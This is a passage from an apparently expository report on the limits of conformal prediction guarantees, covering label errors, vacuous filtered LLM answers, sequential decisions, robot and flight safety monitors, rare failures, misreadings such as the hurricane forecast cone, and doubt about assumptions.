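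A patient can also have several acceptable plans. In an example from Brodeur and colleagues, doctors may sacrifice one of a patient's parotid (salivary) glands to spare the other. One plan gives the left gland a high dose and the right gland a low one, and another does the reverse. Intervals wide enough to include both plans also include a plan with a high dose to both glands, which no doctor would accept. Conversely, where the dose falls steeply at the edge of a tumour, a tiny shift in position can put a voxel's dose outside its interval with no clinical consequence.

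They recommend that future work target clinically meaningful properties of the whole plan. For the spinal cord, the score could be the amount by which the highest planned dose exceeds the highest predicted dose. This would give an upper limit on the cord's highest planned dose that holds for at least 90% of patients, which a doctor could compare directly with the dose the cord tolerates. The limit would still refer to the reference plan, but would concern the organ and the type of error that matter.

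### When the recorded answer is wrong

Calibration compares predictions with recorded answers. If a radiologist recorded the wrong diagnosis, the method treats that diagnosis as correct. Let e be the share of cases with a wrong recorded answer. The true answer can be missing from the list only if the recorded answer is missing or the two differ, so

P(the list contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α − e.

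If 5% of the scan tool's recorded diagnoses are wrong, a 90% target guarantees only 85% coverage of the true diagnoses. Actual coverage depends on the kind of error. Suppose the errors are clerical and unrelated to the scan, so the tool's list includes the wrong diagnosis only 20% of the time. To cover 90% of all recorded diagnoses, the tool must then cover about 94% of the correctly recorded ones, because 0.95 × 0.937 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.90. If it covers the true diagnoses of the mislabelled patients equally well, true coverage is also about 94%, and the only effect of the errors is to make the lists longer.

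Errors in the recorded diagnoses are much worse when the model shares them. Suppose the hospital's doctors mistake the early stage of one disease for another, and the model learned the same mistake from their records, so the list for these patients always contains the wrong diagnosis and never the right one. If they make up 5% of all patients, coverage of the recorded diagnoses is still 90%, but true coverage is 85%. An audit that relies on the same doctors would report 90% in both situations.

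Agreement between annotators gives some idea of how large e might be. In the label check by Chen and colleagues, the two graduate students disagreed on 27% of the claims. If each claim is either true or false, exactly one student was wrong each time they disagreed, so their error rates average at least 13.5%. They may also have both been wrong on some claims where they agreed. Chen and colleagues take gpt-5-nano's similar agreement with each student as support for using it as a judge. This is fair evidence that the model is no more erratic than a student, but it doesn't show how often either is right.

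A filter calibrated on these labels limits how often a filtered answer contains a claim that gpt-5-nano would label false. When labelling against a reference text, gpt-5-nano was instructed to accept a claim if the text supported it, so an error in the text could pass as a fact. gpt-5-nano also wrote the reference texts for the mathematics problems. Longer answers are more likely to contain a labelling error. If each label is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten labels in a ten-claim answer are right only about 60% of the time.

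More calibration cases with the same labels would not reduce e. A clinic can instead obtain a better reference answer, such as a biopsy result or the joint opinion of several specialists, for a small random sample of cases and count how often the lists contain that answer.

### Success with nothing in it

A filter that deletes doubtful claims can satisfy its guarantee by deleting everything. An empty answer contains no false claims, so the usual measure of factuality counts it as a success. Chen and colleagues found that filters set to a high target often produced empty answers, even though the model had received a reference text with enough information to answer the question.

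They propose two measures to expose this. The non-empty rate, R, is the share of answers that keep at least one claim. Non-vacuous empirical factuality, V, is the share of those non-empty answers in which every remaining claim is true. Ordinary factuality F combines the two:

F = (1 − R) + R × V.

A filter with 90% factuality and a non-empty rate of 40% returns 600 empty answers and 400 non-empty ones out of 1,000. Empty answers contain no false claims, so the 100 failures must all be among the 400. V is therefore 300/400, or 75%, and a quarter of the non-empty answers contain a false claim. If the non-empty rate were 10%, every non-empty answer could contain one. The conformal guarantee applies only to F, the rate over all answers. It does not limit errors among the non-empty answers, for the same reason that it did not limit errors among the short lists doctors act on.

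How much of an answer survives depends heavily on the score. In the experiments, giving the scoring model the reference text raised the non-empty rate, with the largest gains at high targets. A larger scoring model was not reliably better. On all three benchmarks, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model preserved useful answers as well as the 32-billion-parameter one.

A non-empty answer can still be useless, for example a biography reduced to the subject's name and profession. Chen and colleagues therefore also measure sufficient correctness, the share of questions for which the filtered answer still contains enough correct information. Conditional sufficient correctness is the same share among only the questions whose unfiltered answer was sufficient. If 700 of 1,000 answers were sufficient before filtering and 280 afterwards, the two measures are 28% and 40%. The filter made 60% of the sufficient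 answers insufficient, and the other 300 answers were already insufficient before filtering.

Deleting a true claim can make an answer more dangerous. Suppose a model recommends a drug and adds that people with kidney disease should not take it. If the filter finds too little support for the warning and removes it, the remaining recommendation may still be true as a general statement. The answer then counts as factual and non-empty, but a patient with kidney disease is worse off than without the filter.

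### Many decisions in a row

A guarantee for one decision can be weak for a series of them. If each of 20 steps succeeds with 95% probability, independently of the others, the probability that all 20 succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Without independence, it could be anywhere from 0%, if every run fails at exactly one step, to 95%, if the same 5% of runs fail at every step.

The union bound limits the probability that at least one step fails to the sum of the steps' individual failure probabilities, however the failures are related. To keep this probability at or below 5% over 20 steps, developers can set the miss rate for each step to 0.05/20 = 0.25%. This requires at least 399 calibration cases, because the smallest miss rate that n cases can support without an infinite threshold is 1/(n+1). If the steps are independent, all 20 then succeed 95.1% of the time, which is close to the 95% that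 the bound guarantees. The bound is much stricter than necessary when misses tend to coincide.

Developers can also treat the whole run as one case and score it by its worst step, as in the every-voxel version of the radiotherapy method. A 95% target then requires only 19 calibration runs. At 20 steps each, that is 380 steps to label, about as many as before. The guarantee holds however the steps within a run depend on each other, as long as the runs are exchangeable. But one bad step sets the threshold for all runs, which can make the prediction sets very wide.

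With either minimum size, there is about a 14% chance that the actual miss rate is more than twice the target. This applies to the miss rate per step with 399 single steps and to the miss rate per run with 19 runs.

The union bound also requires the new score at each step to be exchangeable with the calibration scores. This is hard to ensure when the system's actions determine which situations it faces next. A robot that turns left at step 3 faces different situations at step 4 than one that turns right, so calibration cases from an earlier version of its controller may no longer be representative.

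### Missed alerts, unsafe actions and whole trajectories

Robotics researchers have used conformal prediction to bound several kinds of failure. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, built an alarm for test pilots who perform risky manoeuvres in aircraft whose exact behaviour is still unknown. They simulated a manoeuvre in which the pilot pushes the rudder one way for a second and then the other. A flight counted as unsafe if the sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g. The alarm compares the aircraft's predicted state with states from earlier safe and unsafe simulations.

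The alarm was calibrated on 50 simulated flights that became unsafe. The guarantee is that, among flights that will become unsafe, at most a chosen share ε will have no alarm at least 0.25 seconds beforehand. In tests with ten such datasets and 500 flights, the miss rate stayed below ε. This is good evidence that the calibration step works under simulated conditions, but the guarantee limits only missed alerts. An alarm that sounded constantly would satisfy it. A pilot also has to hear the alarm, react and recover the aircraft, and a quarter of a second is very little time to do so.

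The guarantee also assumes that the real aircraft's parameters are a random draw from the range used in simulation. In Feldman and colleagues' setup, those parameters fully determine the flight. A 5% miss rate therefore means the alarm would fail for 5% of the aircraft that might become unsafe in this manoeuvre. If the real aircraft is one of them, the alarm fails every time the pilot repeats the manoeuvre.

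Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, bound the probability of a different event, that a robot accepts an unsafe action. Their robot arm tilts an opaque bottle that is either empty or full of rice. Before each movement, a learned model predicts the chance of a spill, and the robot stops if the prediction is above a threshold. A camera-only model predicted a spill probability below 0.2 for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. Kim and colleagues used 50 recorded spills to set the threshold so that the robot would accept about 12% of spilling movements, assuming new attempts are exchangeable with those 50.

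With a full bottle, the camera-only robot spilled rice in 7 of 50 trials (14%). This fits the 12% target, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 27%. A version that also had a touch sensor did equally well. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the camera-only robot allowed the movement in 18% of trials and the robot with touch in 60%. Both had the same guarantee for spills, which does not limit how often a robot refuses a safe action.

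Stopping an unsafe action helps only if the robot has a safer one to take. In another experiment, which did not use conformal calibration, Kim and colleagues had the arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate, with a learned controller meant to take over before the wax overheated. When the model had trained only on camera images, the controller left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20 trials. When training also included thermal images, it lifted the pan in all 20. A perfectly calibrated alarm would not have helped the camera-only controller, because the controller had not learned to lift the pan to prevent overheating.

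A guarantee for individual moments can also be very different from the probability that a whole trip is safe. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, simulated a car overtaking another on a road with oncoming traffic. A simple controller drives the car, and a safety filter switches to a learned backup controller when danger seems near. The filter estimates how safe the backup would keep the car, and Tabbara and colleagues subtract from this estimate a margin calibrated on 10,000 states. In any one state, the actual safety value then has a 94% probability of being at least as high as the reduced estimate, if the states met on the road are exchangeable with the calibration states.

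Tabbara and colleagues trained five such filters and ran 50 trials with each. With four of them, the vehicle collided or left the road in 2% to 8% of trials, and with the fifth it did so in 22%. With the simple controller alone, it did so in 46%. They explain that the worst filter had the largest safety margin, so it switched to the backup earliest, often in situations unlike those in which the backup had trained. They also acknowledge that changing the switching rule can break exchangeability. Even if exchangeability held, a 6% miss rate per state would give no useful guarantee for a trip of up to 200 steps, because the union bound is 200 × 6%, far above 100%.

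They therefore add a second stage that tests whole trips. They run the finished system from N independent starting positions, drawn from the distribution expected in use, and count the k trips that end in failure. They describe the probability of a safe trip by a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. Their derivation sets the permitted miss rate from k after the count, but the conformal theorem requires fixing it beforehand, a confusion that Coppola and Mazo warned about. The lower 5% point of the Beta distribution is still a valid bound, because it is exactly the classical Clopper–Pearson bound. A combination of all five filters failed in 2 of 50 trials, so one can claim with 95% confidence that at least 88% of its trips are safe. This claim covers the event that matters, a trip without a crash, but only for trips that start like the simulated ones.

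### Failures too rare to calibrate for

Guaranteeing a very low failure rate requires a very large sample. Lindemann and Deshmukh point out in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* that the threshold's rank must not exceed the number of calibration cases. A miss rate of one in a million therefore requires at least 999,999 calibration cases. Aviation's targets for catastrophic failures are even stricter.

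The minimum of 999,999 cases isn't enough for confidence in one particular tool. With that many, the threshold is the worst score among the cases, and the chance that the tool's actual miss rate is above one in a million is (1 − 10⁻⁶)⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹, or about 37%. Reducing this chance to 5% takes about three million cases.

The same arithmetic applies to testing a finished system without any conformal method. If the system fails each trial with probability p, it passes N independent trials with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/N, known as the rule of three. After 3,000 trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand.

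| Highest acceptable failure rate | Fewest calibration cases for a finite threshold | Trials without failure for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 19 | 59 |
| 1 in 400 | 399 | 1,197 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 999,999 | about 3 million |

A clinic that scans 10,000 patients a year would need a century to collect a million cases, and its scanners and patients would change too much in that time for the cases to stay exchangeable. Simulation can produce enough cases quickly, as it did for the flight alarm, but the guarantee then applies to simulated cases, not necessarily to real ones.

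Engineers can sometimes establish a low failure rate by multiplying two higher rates. If one flight in 10,000 becomes unsafe and the alarm misses at most 2% of those, then at most one flight in 500,000 is unsafe without an alert. Fifty unsafe examples are just enough to support the 2% bound, since 1/51 is slightly below 2%. The one-in-10,000 rate needs separate evidence, such as about 30,000 real flights with none unsafe, and the simulated unsafe flights used for the 2% bound have to resemble real ones.

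Label errors set a further limit. If one recorded diagnosis in 1,000 is wrong, a million calibration cases include about 1,000 wrong diagnoses. At a target of one miss in a million, the threshold is the worst calibration score, which very probably belongs to one of those errors. The tool would then list almost every diagnosis for every patient because of one mislabeled case.

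## How coverage claims are misread

Even if patients are exchangeable and every recorded diagnosis is right, people can make bad decisions when they misread a coverage figure. The evidence on how people read these figures is patchy. Some of it consists of misstatements in published papers. The largest survey is about hurricane forecasts, which use a similar kind of coverage region. A few experiments have shown people conformal prediction sets, but they measured whether people chose correctly, not what they thought the percentage meant.

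### Errors in print

*Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024) lists four misconceptions that Jessica Hullman, who studies how people make decisions with data and models, found in papers on medical uses of conformal prediction. She gives examples but no counts, so her list shows that these errors occur in print but not how common they are.

One misreading is that the coverage percentage applies to each patient. Hullman's example is a 2023 *Nature Medicine* commentary by Banerji and others, which criticizes AI developers for optimizing accuracy over whole populations when every patient is unique. It recommends conformal prediction as a tool "that can produce personalized measures of uncertainty". As explained earlier, no method can guarantee coverage for each patient without further assumptions.

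The error is easy to make because the scan tool computes the list from one patient's scan, and a harder scan usually gets a longer list. In a reply to a reader, Hullman writes that people confuse using a patient's own information to build the set with having the stated coverage for that patient. Some conformal tools list every possible answer for one case and none for another. The full list is certain to contain the correct answer and the empty one is certain not to, so 90% is the wrong probability for both cases.

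Supporters of the method make the same mistake. In *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, Bellotti and Zhao (2025) introduce prediction sets with the example of a patient whose set is "B or D" at a 95% level. They explain this as a 95% probability that he has one of those two diseases. They later describe a tool with a 90% target that covers 94% of men and 85% of women. For that tool, interpreting the target as a patient's own probability would be wrong for both sexes. Bellotti and Zhao clearly know that coverage can vary between groups, but a reader who stops after the first example would not learn this.

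The nonconformity score rates how badly a candidate answer fits a case, but Hullman has seen papers that describe it as a measure of how strange the case itself is, as if it could detect distribution shift. Suppose someone gives a tool that lists possible diagnoses for a scan an image of the wrong part of the body. If one of the usual diagnoses happens to get a very high softmax value, the tool lists only that diagnosis, and its output looks the same as it would for an easy case.

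An unfamiliar case may get a large prediction set, a small one or an empty one, depending on the model and the score. Bellotti and Zhao expect an unusual case to fit badly and therefore to get a large set, which would serve as a warning. But the method leaves out answers that fit badly, so a case that fits badly with every answer gets an empty set.

Developers can design a score to find unusual inputs, and Bellotti and Zhao cite an experiment that did this successfully with ship routes. A reader's comment under an earlier post of Hullman's, *The ML uncertainty revolution is … now?*, points out that calibration can control how often such a detector raises false alarms, but not how often it misses unusual inputs. If a clinic calibrates a detector to flag 5% of ordinary scans, the calibration doesn't show what share of unusual scans the detector will flag, because the calibration set contained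 none.

Some papers correctly warn that the standard method relies on exchangeability, but then cite newer methods as if they had removed the problem. Hullman points out that even the method of Gibbs and others, which she thinks assumes the least, requires the user to choose a class of functions that covers the relevant shifts. A claim that a method is "valid under distribution shift" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which shifts.

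Some papers reject conformal prediction for medicine because its coverage is unreliable in subgroups or after a distribution shift. Hullman objects that they treat the whole field as if it consisted of the simplest method, split conformal prediction with marginal coverage. Her objection is strong for subgroups, because developers with enough cases can set separate thresholds for groups or diagnoses. It is weaker for shifts, because every remedy needs information about the shift that a hospital may not have.

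Press releases leave even less room for conditions. The Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU, 2026) announced TRUECAM, a framework that classifies lung cancer subtypes from images of tissue slides, as "enhancing the verifiable reliability of data and AI models". With a conformal guarantee, a hospital can verify only an average error rate on slides like those used for calibration. The quoted phrase can mean that, but a reader could also take it to mean that someone has verified each patient's result. The phrase isn't false, but a hospital would need to know the error rate, the population and the assumptions before acting on it.

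### What confidence intervals suggest

Hullman and colleagues compare the first of these errors with a well-known misreading of confidence intervals. A 95% confidence interval is a range for a fixed unknown quantity, such as the average effect of a drug. Over many repeated samples, 95% of the intervals constructed this way would contain the true value. People often misread the 95% as the probability that a particular interval contains it. Hullman and colleagues cite Hoekstra and others (2014) for this misreading, and Belia and others (2005) for evidence that even researchers struggle to interpret such intervals.

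People who use statistics for a living make this mistake, so busy doctors probably do too. But the studies looked at confidence intervals, so they don't measure how often doctors misread prediction sets. That rate could plausibly be higher or lower.

A prediction set may be easier to misread because it is about one case. A patient may think that a list of diagnoses attached to her scan describes her, but she has less reason to think that about an interval for a drug's average effect. In *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?*, Hullman suggests that conformal intervals may mislead some people more than ordinary ones for this reason. She also mentions a colleague who finds many doctors comfortable with confidence intervals, but their comfort is weak evidence that they understand them.

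The true average effect of a drug usually stays unknown, so nobody sees when an interval misses it. But a patient's true diagnosis often becomes known later, and a doctor may learn from experience that lists with one diagnosis are wrong more often than she assumed. This learning is slow if misses are rare, and it fails if patients whom the tool classified as healthy never come back.

Specialists have also had to ask what the claim means. A reader commenting on Hullman's earlier post asked whether "contains the true value 90% of the time" was literally true or a shorthand. Anastasios Angelopoulos, co-author of the tutorial that supplied the proof in the first section, replied that it was true "ON AVERAGE" and that the method may make all its errors on one class. Hullman, who had invited corrections, also wrote in the post that new cases must come from the distribution on which the model was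 trained. They must instead come from the same distribution as the calibration cases, as her later paper correctly states.

### The hurricane forecast cone

The National Hurricane Center, the US agency that forecasts tropical storms in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, has published a coverage region since 2002. The region is a cone on a map that widens from the storm along its forecast track. Forecasters construct it from errors in past forecasts, according to the center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*.

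1. For each forecast period, such as 24 or 120 hours, they measure how far storms ended up from their forecast positions over the previous five years.
2. They find the distance that two-thirds of these errors did not exceed.
3. They place a circle with that radius around the new storm's forecast position for that time.
4. They enclose the area that the circles sweep out along the track.

The method for drawing the hurricane forecast cone is very close to split conformal prediction, with forecast error distances as nonconformity scores and a target level of two-thirds. The circles that form the cone are the same size for every Atlantic storm in a season, so the cone is no wider for a storm that forecasters find unusually hard to predict. The two-thirds level is an average over easy and hard storms, and it depends on this year's errors resembling those of the previous five years.

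| Hours ahead | Radius in 2008 (nautical miles) | Radius in 2026 (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 67 | 39 |
| 48 | 118 | 62 |
| 72 | 170 | 95 |
| 120 | 305 | 200 |

The table gives the Atlantic cone radii from the National Hurricane Center's 2008 definition and its current one. The radii have shrunk by a third to a half because forecasts have improved, but someone who thinks the cone shows the size of the storm would conclude that hurricanes have become much smaller.

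The two-thirds probability applies to each circle separately. The agency has estimated that a storm's entire five-day path stays inside the cone about 60–70% of the time. If the errors at the seven forecast times it then used were independent, the storm would be inside all seven circles only (2/3)⁷, or about 6%, of the time. The path figure is much higher partly because a forecast that is accurate at 48 hours tends to be accurate at 72. Most timing errors also don't put a storm outside the cone. A storm that follows the forecast route but moves far too slowly stays inside the cone, even if on Thursday it is outside Thursday's circle.

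Journalists who explain the cone can misstate which event its probability describes. Axios' *The National Hurricane Center's new, experimental forecast cone* (2024) says that a town inside the cone has a two-thirds chance of a direct hit from a storm that makes landfall. Suppose ten towns lie inside the cone, so far apart that a storm can hit only one of them directly. Their chances add up to at most 100%, so the average town's chance is at most 10%. The two-thirds is the chance that the storm's centre will be somewhere in a circle, not that it will pass over any particular place.

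Researchers at the University of Miami (2022) surveyed more than 2,800 Florida residents about the hurricane forecast cone. WUSF (2022), a Florida public broadcaster, reported that 44% wrongly said the cone showed the forecast size of the storm, and 40% wrongly said it showed where damage would occur. Only 18% answered all five questions about the cone correctly. The 18% figure sounds slightly worse than it is, since someone with an independent 71% chance of getting each question right would get all five right 18% of the time. The other two errors are harder to discount, because the questions were basic and the respondents live with hurricanes.

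The most dangerous misreading is to treat the cone as the area at risk of damage, because wind and flooding reach far beyond the path of the storm's centre. The centre can stay inside the cone for five days while the storm destroys houses outside it. Similarly, the scan tool's output can include the correct answer and the outcome can still be unsafe.

Each misreading of the cone has a plausible counterpart for the scan tool.

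| Misreading of the cone | Possible misreading of the list | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A wide cone means a large storm | A long list means a serious illness | Length reflects how uncertain the model is |
| Places outside the cone are safe | Diagnoses not on the list are ruled out | One patient in ten may have an unlisted disease |
| Each town inside has a two-thirds chance of a hit | Each listed diagnosis has a 90% chance | The chances of competing diagnoses can't exceed 100% in total |

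The survey doesn't measure how many doctors would make the errors in the middle column, since doctors have more training than the general public and a list of words doesn't look like a danger zone on a map. It does show that publishing a coverage region for more than a decade, with its definition on a public website, was not enough to make people understand it.

In response to such findings, the agency's 2026 product update changes the standard graphic to show storm watches and warnings inland as well as on the coast. Florida State University researchers surveyed people in Florida and Georgia about this design while it was still experimental. Those who saw it were better at identifying areas under a watch, but they did not perceive more risk or make more plans to avoid danger. Helping people read a graphic correctly may therefore do little to change what they do. Comparing two graphics cannot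 show whether people's sense of risk was too low to begin with, so it cannot settle whether this is a failure.

A second experiment changes the coverage itself. The National Weather Service's *Soliciting Comments on the Experimental Tropical Cyclone Track and Error Cone Graphics* (2026) announces a trial 90% cone alongside the standard one and invites comments until the end of November. The trial cone is built from ellipses instead of circles, to account separately for errors in a storm's speed and direction. PreventionWeb reports that this lets forecasters alert more people without the cone covering much more territory.

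The agency says it bases the axes of each new ellipse on the 90th percentile of the two kinds of error, and expects the ellipse to contain the storm's centre 90% of the time. If each axis were simply the 90th percentile of its own error, and the errors were independent and normally distributed, the ellipse would contain the centre only about 74% of the time. To reach 90%, forecasters have to choose the axes jointly. The trial may make the cone a better guide to where the centre will go, but even with higher coverage it doesn't show where damage will occur.

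### Experiments with prediction sets

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang and others (2024) asked people to label photographs with or without help from an image classifier. Participants saw no prediction, the classifier's top prediction, its top ten, or a conformal prediction set with a 95% coverage target. The top-one and top-ten displays included softmax values. Some photographs came from the classifier's usual distribution, and others had been altered so that they fell outside it. The researchers recorded whether each answer was right and how far wrong answers were from the true label in a hierarchy of concepts. Hullman, a co-author, describes the study in a blog post.

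On ordinary photographs, prediction sets helped people little more than the top one or top ten predictions did, and they lowered accuracy for some types of image. The sets averaged about 11 labels for easy images and 30 for hard ones. On altered photographs, people were slightly more accurate with prediction sets than with either alternative, even though the sets were longer, averaging about 17 labels for easy images and 61 for hard ones.

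The conformal prediction sets probably had an advantage on altered photographs because they included the correct label more often. Among the altered photographs that participants saw, the correct label was in 95% of the prediction sets, 83% of the top-ten lists and 70% of the top-one displays. This difference would help even someone who ignored the stated coverage percentage. Hullman adds that the team would ideally have tested sets whose stated coverage was false, but the alterations they used did not reduce coverage enough. We therefore can't learn from the study what happens when people rely on a guarantee that has failed.

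In a preregistered randomized trial, Cresswell and others (2024) found that people were more accurate with conformal prediction sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage guarantee, according to a comment under Hullman's post on when sets are helpful. This is better evidence that varying the size of the set helps, because a difference in coverage cannot explain the result. It doesn't show that the guarantee helps, since both groups had it.

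Neither comparison isolates how people interpreted the percentage. People can do well by treating the list as suggestions without ever thinking about coverage, and even someone who understands coverage perfectly can choose the wrong label, because the percentage doesn't indicate which item is correct. A more direct test would give people identical lists with different stated percentages, or ask them how many of 100 one-item lists they expect to be right.

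Accuracy is an imperfect measure of good decisions. Hullman and colleagues describe a doctor who diagnoses melanoma from a photograph because it is the most likely cause of what she sees, but the patient turns out to have psoriasis. If 70% of such photographs show melanoma, she will be wrong in 30% of cases, and nobody with the same information could do better. Accuracy also doesn't reflect how much harm each error causes. If psoriasis were more likely but a missed melanoma could be fatal, following up on melanoma might be the best decision, even though it would usually look like an error afterwards.

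Labelling photographs largely avoids both complications, since the answers are clear and the stakes are low. Hullman says she would rather have studied medical decisions, but physicians are hard to recruit. The results are therefore better evidence of whether a list helps people recognize an answer than of whether it helps them act under uncertainty.

### Does an average guarantee help anyone decide?

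The computer scientist Ben Recht has argued on his blog that coverage guarantees usually don't help people make decisions. Hullman summarizes his main objections. Decision-makers want coverage for the case in front of them, and marginal coverage doesn't provide it. Acting on predictions changes which cases arrive later, which breaks exchangeability. And when people can correct a bad decision afterwards, Recht thinks a single prediction followed by a correction is nearly as good as an optimal choice.

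Recht complains that researchers care more about having a guarantee than about whether the resulting sets are useful, and remarks that one can get 95% coverage from two data points. With only two calibration cases, the ordinary rule would meet the guarantee by listing every answer, which makes the output worthless.

Hullman accepts most of this but thinks it proves too little. Whether a prediction set is useful depends on what the decision-maker would have had without it. A hurried doctor who sees three diagnoses may consider one she would have overlooked, even if the 90% coverage figure is not quite right. The length of the list also gives her some idea of how uncertain the model is. Hullman thinks experiments are needed to determine whether these benefits outweigh the distraction of wrong diagnoses.

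Recht's argument about corrections works best for frequent, low-stakes decisions. A streaming service that recommends a bad film can recommend another tomorrow, but a surgeon who removes a healthy kidney can't undo the mistake. In the discussion under Hullman's post, the statistician Andrew Gelman gives the example of a candidate predicted to get 49% of the vote, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The single prediction is that the candidate loses, but if errors are normally distributed, the candidate has about a 37% chance of winning, which a campaign would want to know.

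John Cherian, a statistician who works on conformal methods, answers Recht differently. In *What is conformal prediction and why should we care about it?*, he compares split conformal prediction with the obvious shortcut of using the 90th smallest of 100 held-out errors for a 90% target. The shortcut has average coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%, while the conformal rule uses the 91st smallest and has 90.1%. The conformal adjustment therefore adds one percentage point to average coverage, whereas random variation in the calibration sample typically moves coverage by about three.

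The correction matters more for strict targets. With the same 100 errors and a 99% target, the shortcut misses 2% of cases on average and the conformal rule misses 1%. Cherian concludes that the method's main value is in holding out data and choosing a good score. He also writes that exact average coverage has limited practical use without a limit on how far coverage can deviate for a single calibration set. He thus concedes much of Recht's point about the guarantee but defends the procedure. His argument suggests that a buyer should care more about the score and the number of calibration cases than about whether coverage is described as guaranteed.

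Hullman and colleagues (2025) examine how a decision-maker could use prediction sets, comparing them with calibrated probabilities, where events given a 20% probability happen 20% of the time. Suppose a missed melanoma is 50 times as harmful as an unnecessary referral. A doctor who wants to minimize average harm should refer a patient if the probability of melanoma is above about 2%. The prediction set "melanoma or harmless mole" is compatible with a melanoma probability of 1% and with one of 60%, so the doctor can't decide from the set alone whether to refer.

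A doctor who always guards against the worst listed possibility would refer both patients. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof by Kiyani and others (2025) that prediction sets are optimal for someone who decides this way, but not everyone should decide this way. For 100 patients who each have a 1% probability of melanoma, referring everyone results in a loss of 100 units, while referring nobody results in an average loss of 50. Calibrated probabilities would be better here, if the doctor had them. But Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks often don't supply them, and that the strongest correction methods need impractical amounts of data when there are many possible labels. In practice, the choice is often between a prediction set and an unreliable softmax value.

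Datta, Polson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* that coverage can certify a system's final output but is not a belief that someone can update with new information. In an invented example, 1,000 patients receive the list "A or B", of whom 600 have disease A, 300 have B and 100 have C. Coverage is 90% among patients with this exact list, which the guarantee does not promise. A blood test then correctly rules out A for the 400 patients who don't have it. Their doctors might conclude that B is 90% certain because it is the only diagnosis left on a 90% list, but only 300 of the 400 (75%) have B.

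Datta and colleagues also prove that a prediction set can depend on facts that are irrelevant to the patient. Suppose a second hospital uses the same scan model but sees more hard scans, so its calibration gives a cut-off of 0.04 instead of 0.06. The harder scan from the first section, whose fourth diagnosis had a softmax value of 0.05, would get four diagnoses at the second hospital and three at the first. The scan is equally informative about the patient's disease at both hospitals, and the prediction sets differ only because the hospitals' other patients differ.

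Datta and colleagues' most abstract result is about betting. Someone who treated conformal prediction's probabilities as odds over an endless sequence of predictions could accept bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. Hospitals don't bet this way, so the practical case rests more on the problems of updating and of moving between sites. Datta and colleagues recommend using a full probability model for updating and conformal prediction as a final check on its output. This is sound advice for teams that have such a model, but many people use conformal prediction because they don't have one.

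Bellotti and Zhao's defense of the method doesn't depend on treating coverage as a belief. They point out that a clinic can compare a coverage claim with results, use a shortfall as a warning that its patients have changed, and report the figures to a regulator. These are advantages over an unchecked softmax value. But Bellotti and Zhao go too far when they infer from any shortfall in use that the data are not exchangeable, because an unlucky calibration draw can also cause a shortfall.

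Bellotti and Zhao also show that developers can repair uneven coverage. On data about incomes and skin lesions, ordinary conformal prediction covered two minority groups much less often than its target, and two group-based methods brought coverage close to the target with larger prediction sets. Their group definitions can also mislead readers. One group consisted of Black women aged 31 to 55 who earned at least $140,000, and income was what the model was predicting. The result therefore measures coverage only among women who turned out to have high incomes. Someone checking for discrimination might mistake it for coverage among all Black women of that age.

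Their broadest claim is that conformal prediction can reduce both excessive and insufficient trust in AI by giving users reliable measures of uncertainty. Their experiments measured coverage and set size, but not how people responded to the sets. Kladny and colleagues warn that a valid guarantee may reassure clinicians and regulators who don't notice that it depends on repeated recalibration or a large calibration set. This prediction also lacks data, but the two-label tool shows how it could come true, since its 90% coverage figure was correct and one in five of its "healthy" results was still wrong.

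## Allowing for doubt about the assumptions

Someone who interprets the scan tool's 90% guarantee correctly still has to allow for the chance that the clinic's patients are not exchangeable with the calibration cases. The assumption doubt is the probability that an assumption behind a guarantee is false in a particular deployment. A short formula combines this probability with the stated miss rate.

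Every miss happens either while the assumptions hold or while they fail, so the probabilities of the two cases add up. This is the law of total probability:

P(miss) = P(miss | assumptions hold) × P(hold) + P(miss | they fail) × P(fail).

The guarantee limits only the first of these four quantities, to α. If d is the assumption doubt and f is the highest plausible miss rate when the assumptions fail, then

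P(miss) ≤ α(1 − d) + f × d.

A reader who knows nothing about f has to set it to 1, which means that every list could be wrong.

Suppose a vendor states a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, the assumption doubt is 2%, and nothing protects patients if the assumptions fail, so the miss rate could then reach 100%. The bound is 0.001 × 0.98 + 1 × 0.02 = 0.02098, or about 2.1%, which is 21 times the stated rate. The increase is much smaller for a tool with a stated miss rate of 10%, a doubt of 5%, and a 36% miss rate if the assumptions fail, which was the average for the language models on MMLU-Pro when their settings didn't match. The bound is then 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.36 × 0.05 = 0.113, or 11.3%, which is 1.13 times the stated rate.

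The next table keeps the doubt at 2% and assumes no protection on failure.

| Stated miss rate | Bound after allowing for doubt | Bound divided by stated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.8% | 1.2 |
| 1% | 3.0% | 3 |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 21 |
| 0.01% | 2.0% | 201 |

Doubt about the assumptions accounts for most of the bound when the stated rate is very low, but adds proportionally little when the rate is high. A vendor who improves the stated rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 lowers the bound by less than a tenth of a percentage point, whereas halving the doubt lowers it by about one percentage point, to 1.1%. In the worst case, the bound stays within twice the stated rate α only if the doubt is no larger than about α.

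The 2.1% is an average across clinics where the assumptions hold and clinics where they fail, and no single clinic would observe it. If the assumptions fail at 20 of 1,000 clinics with 1,000 patients each, the other 980 have about one miss each and the 20 have up to 1,000 each, for an average of up to about 21 per clinic. A clinic doesn't know which group it is in. The average is the right number for weighing expected harm, but it doesn't show that the misses would be concentrated at a few clinics.

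### The collider case

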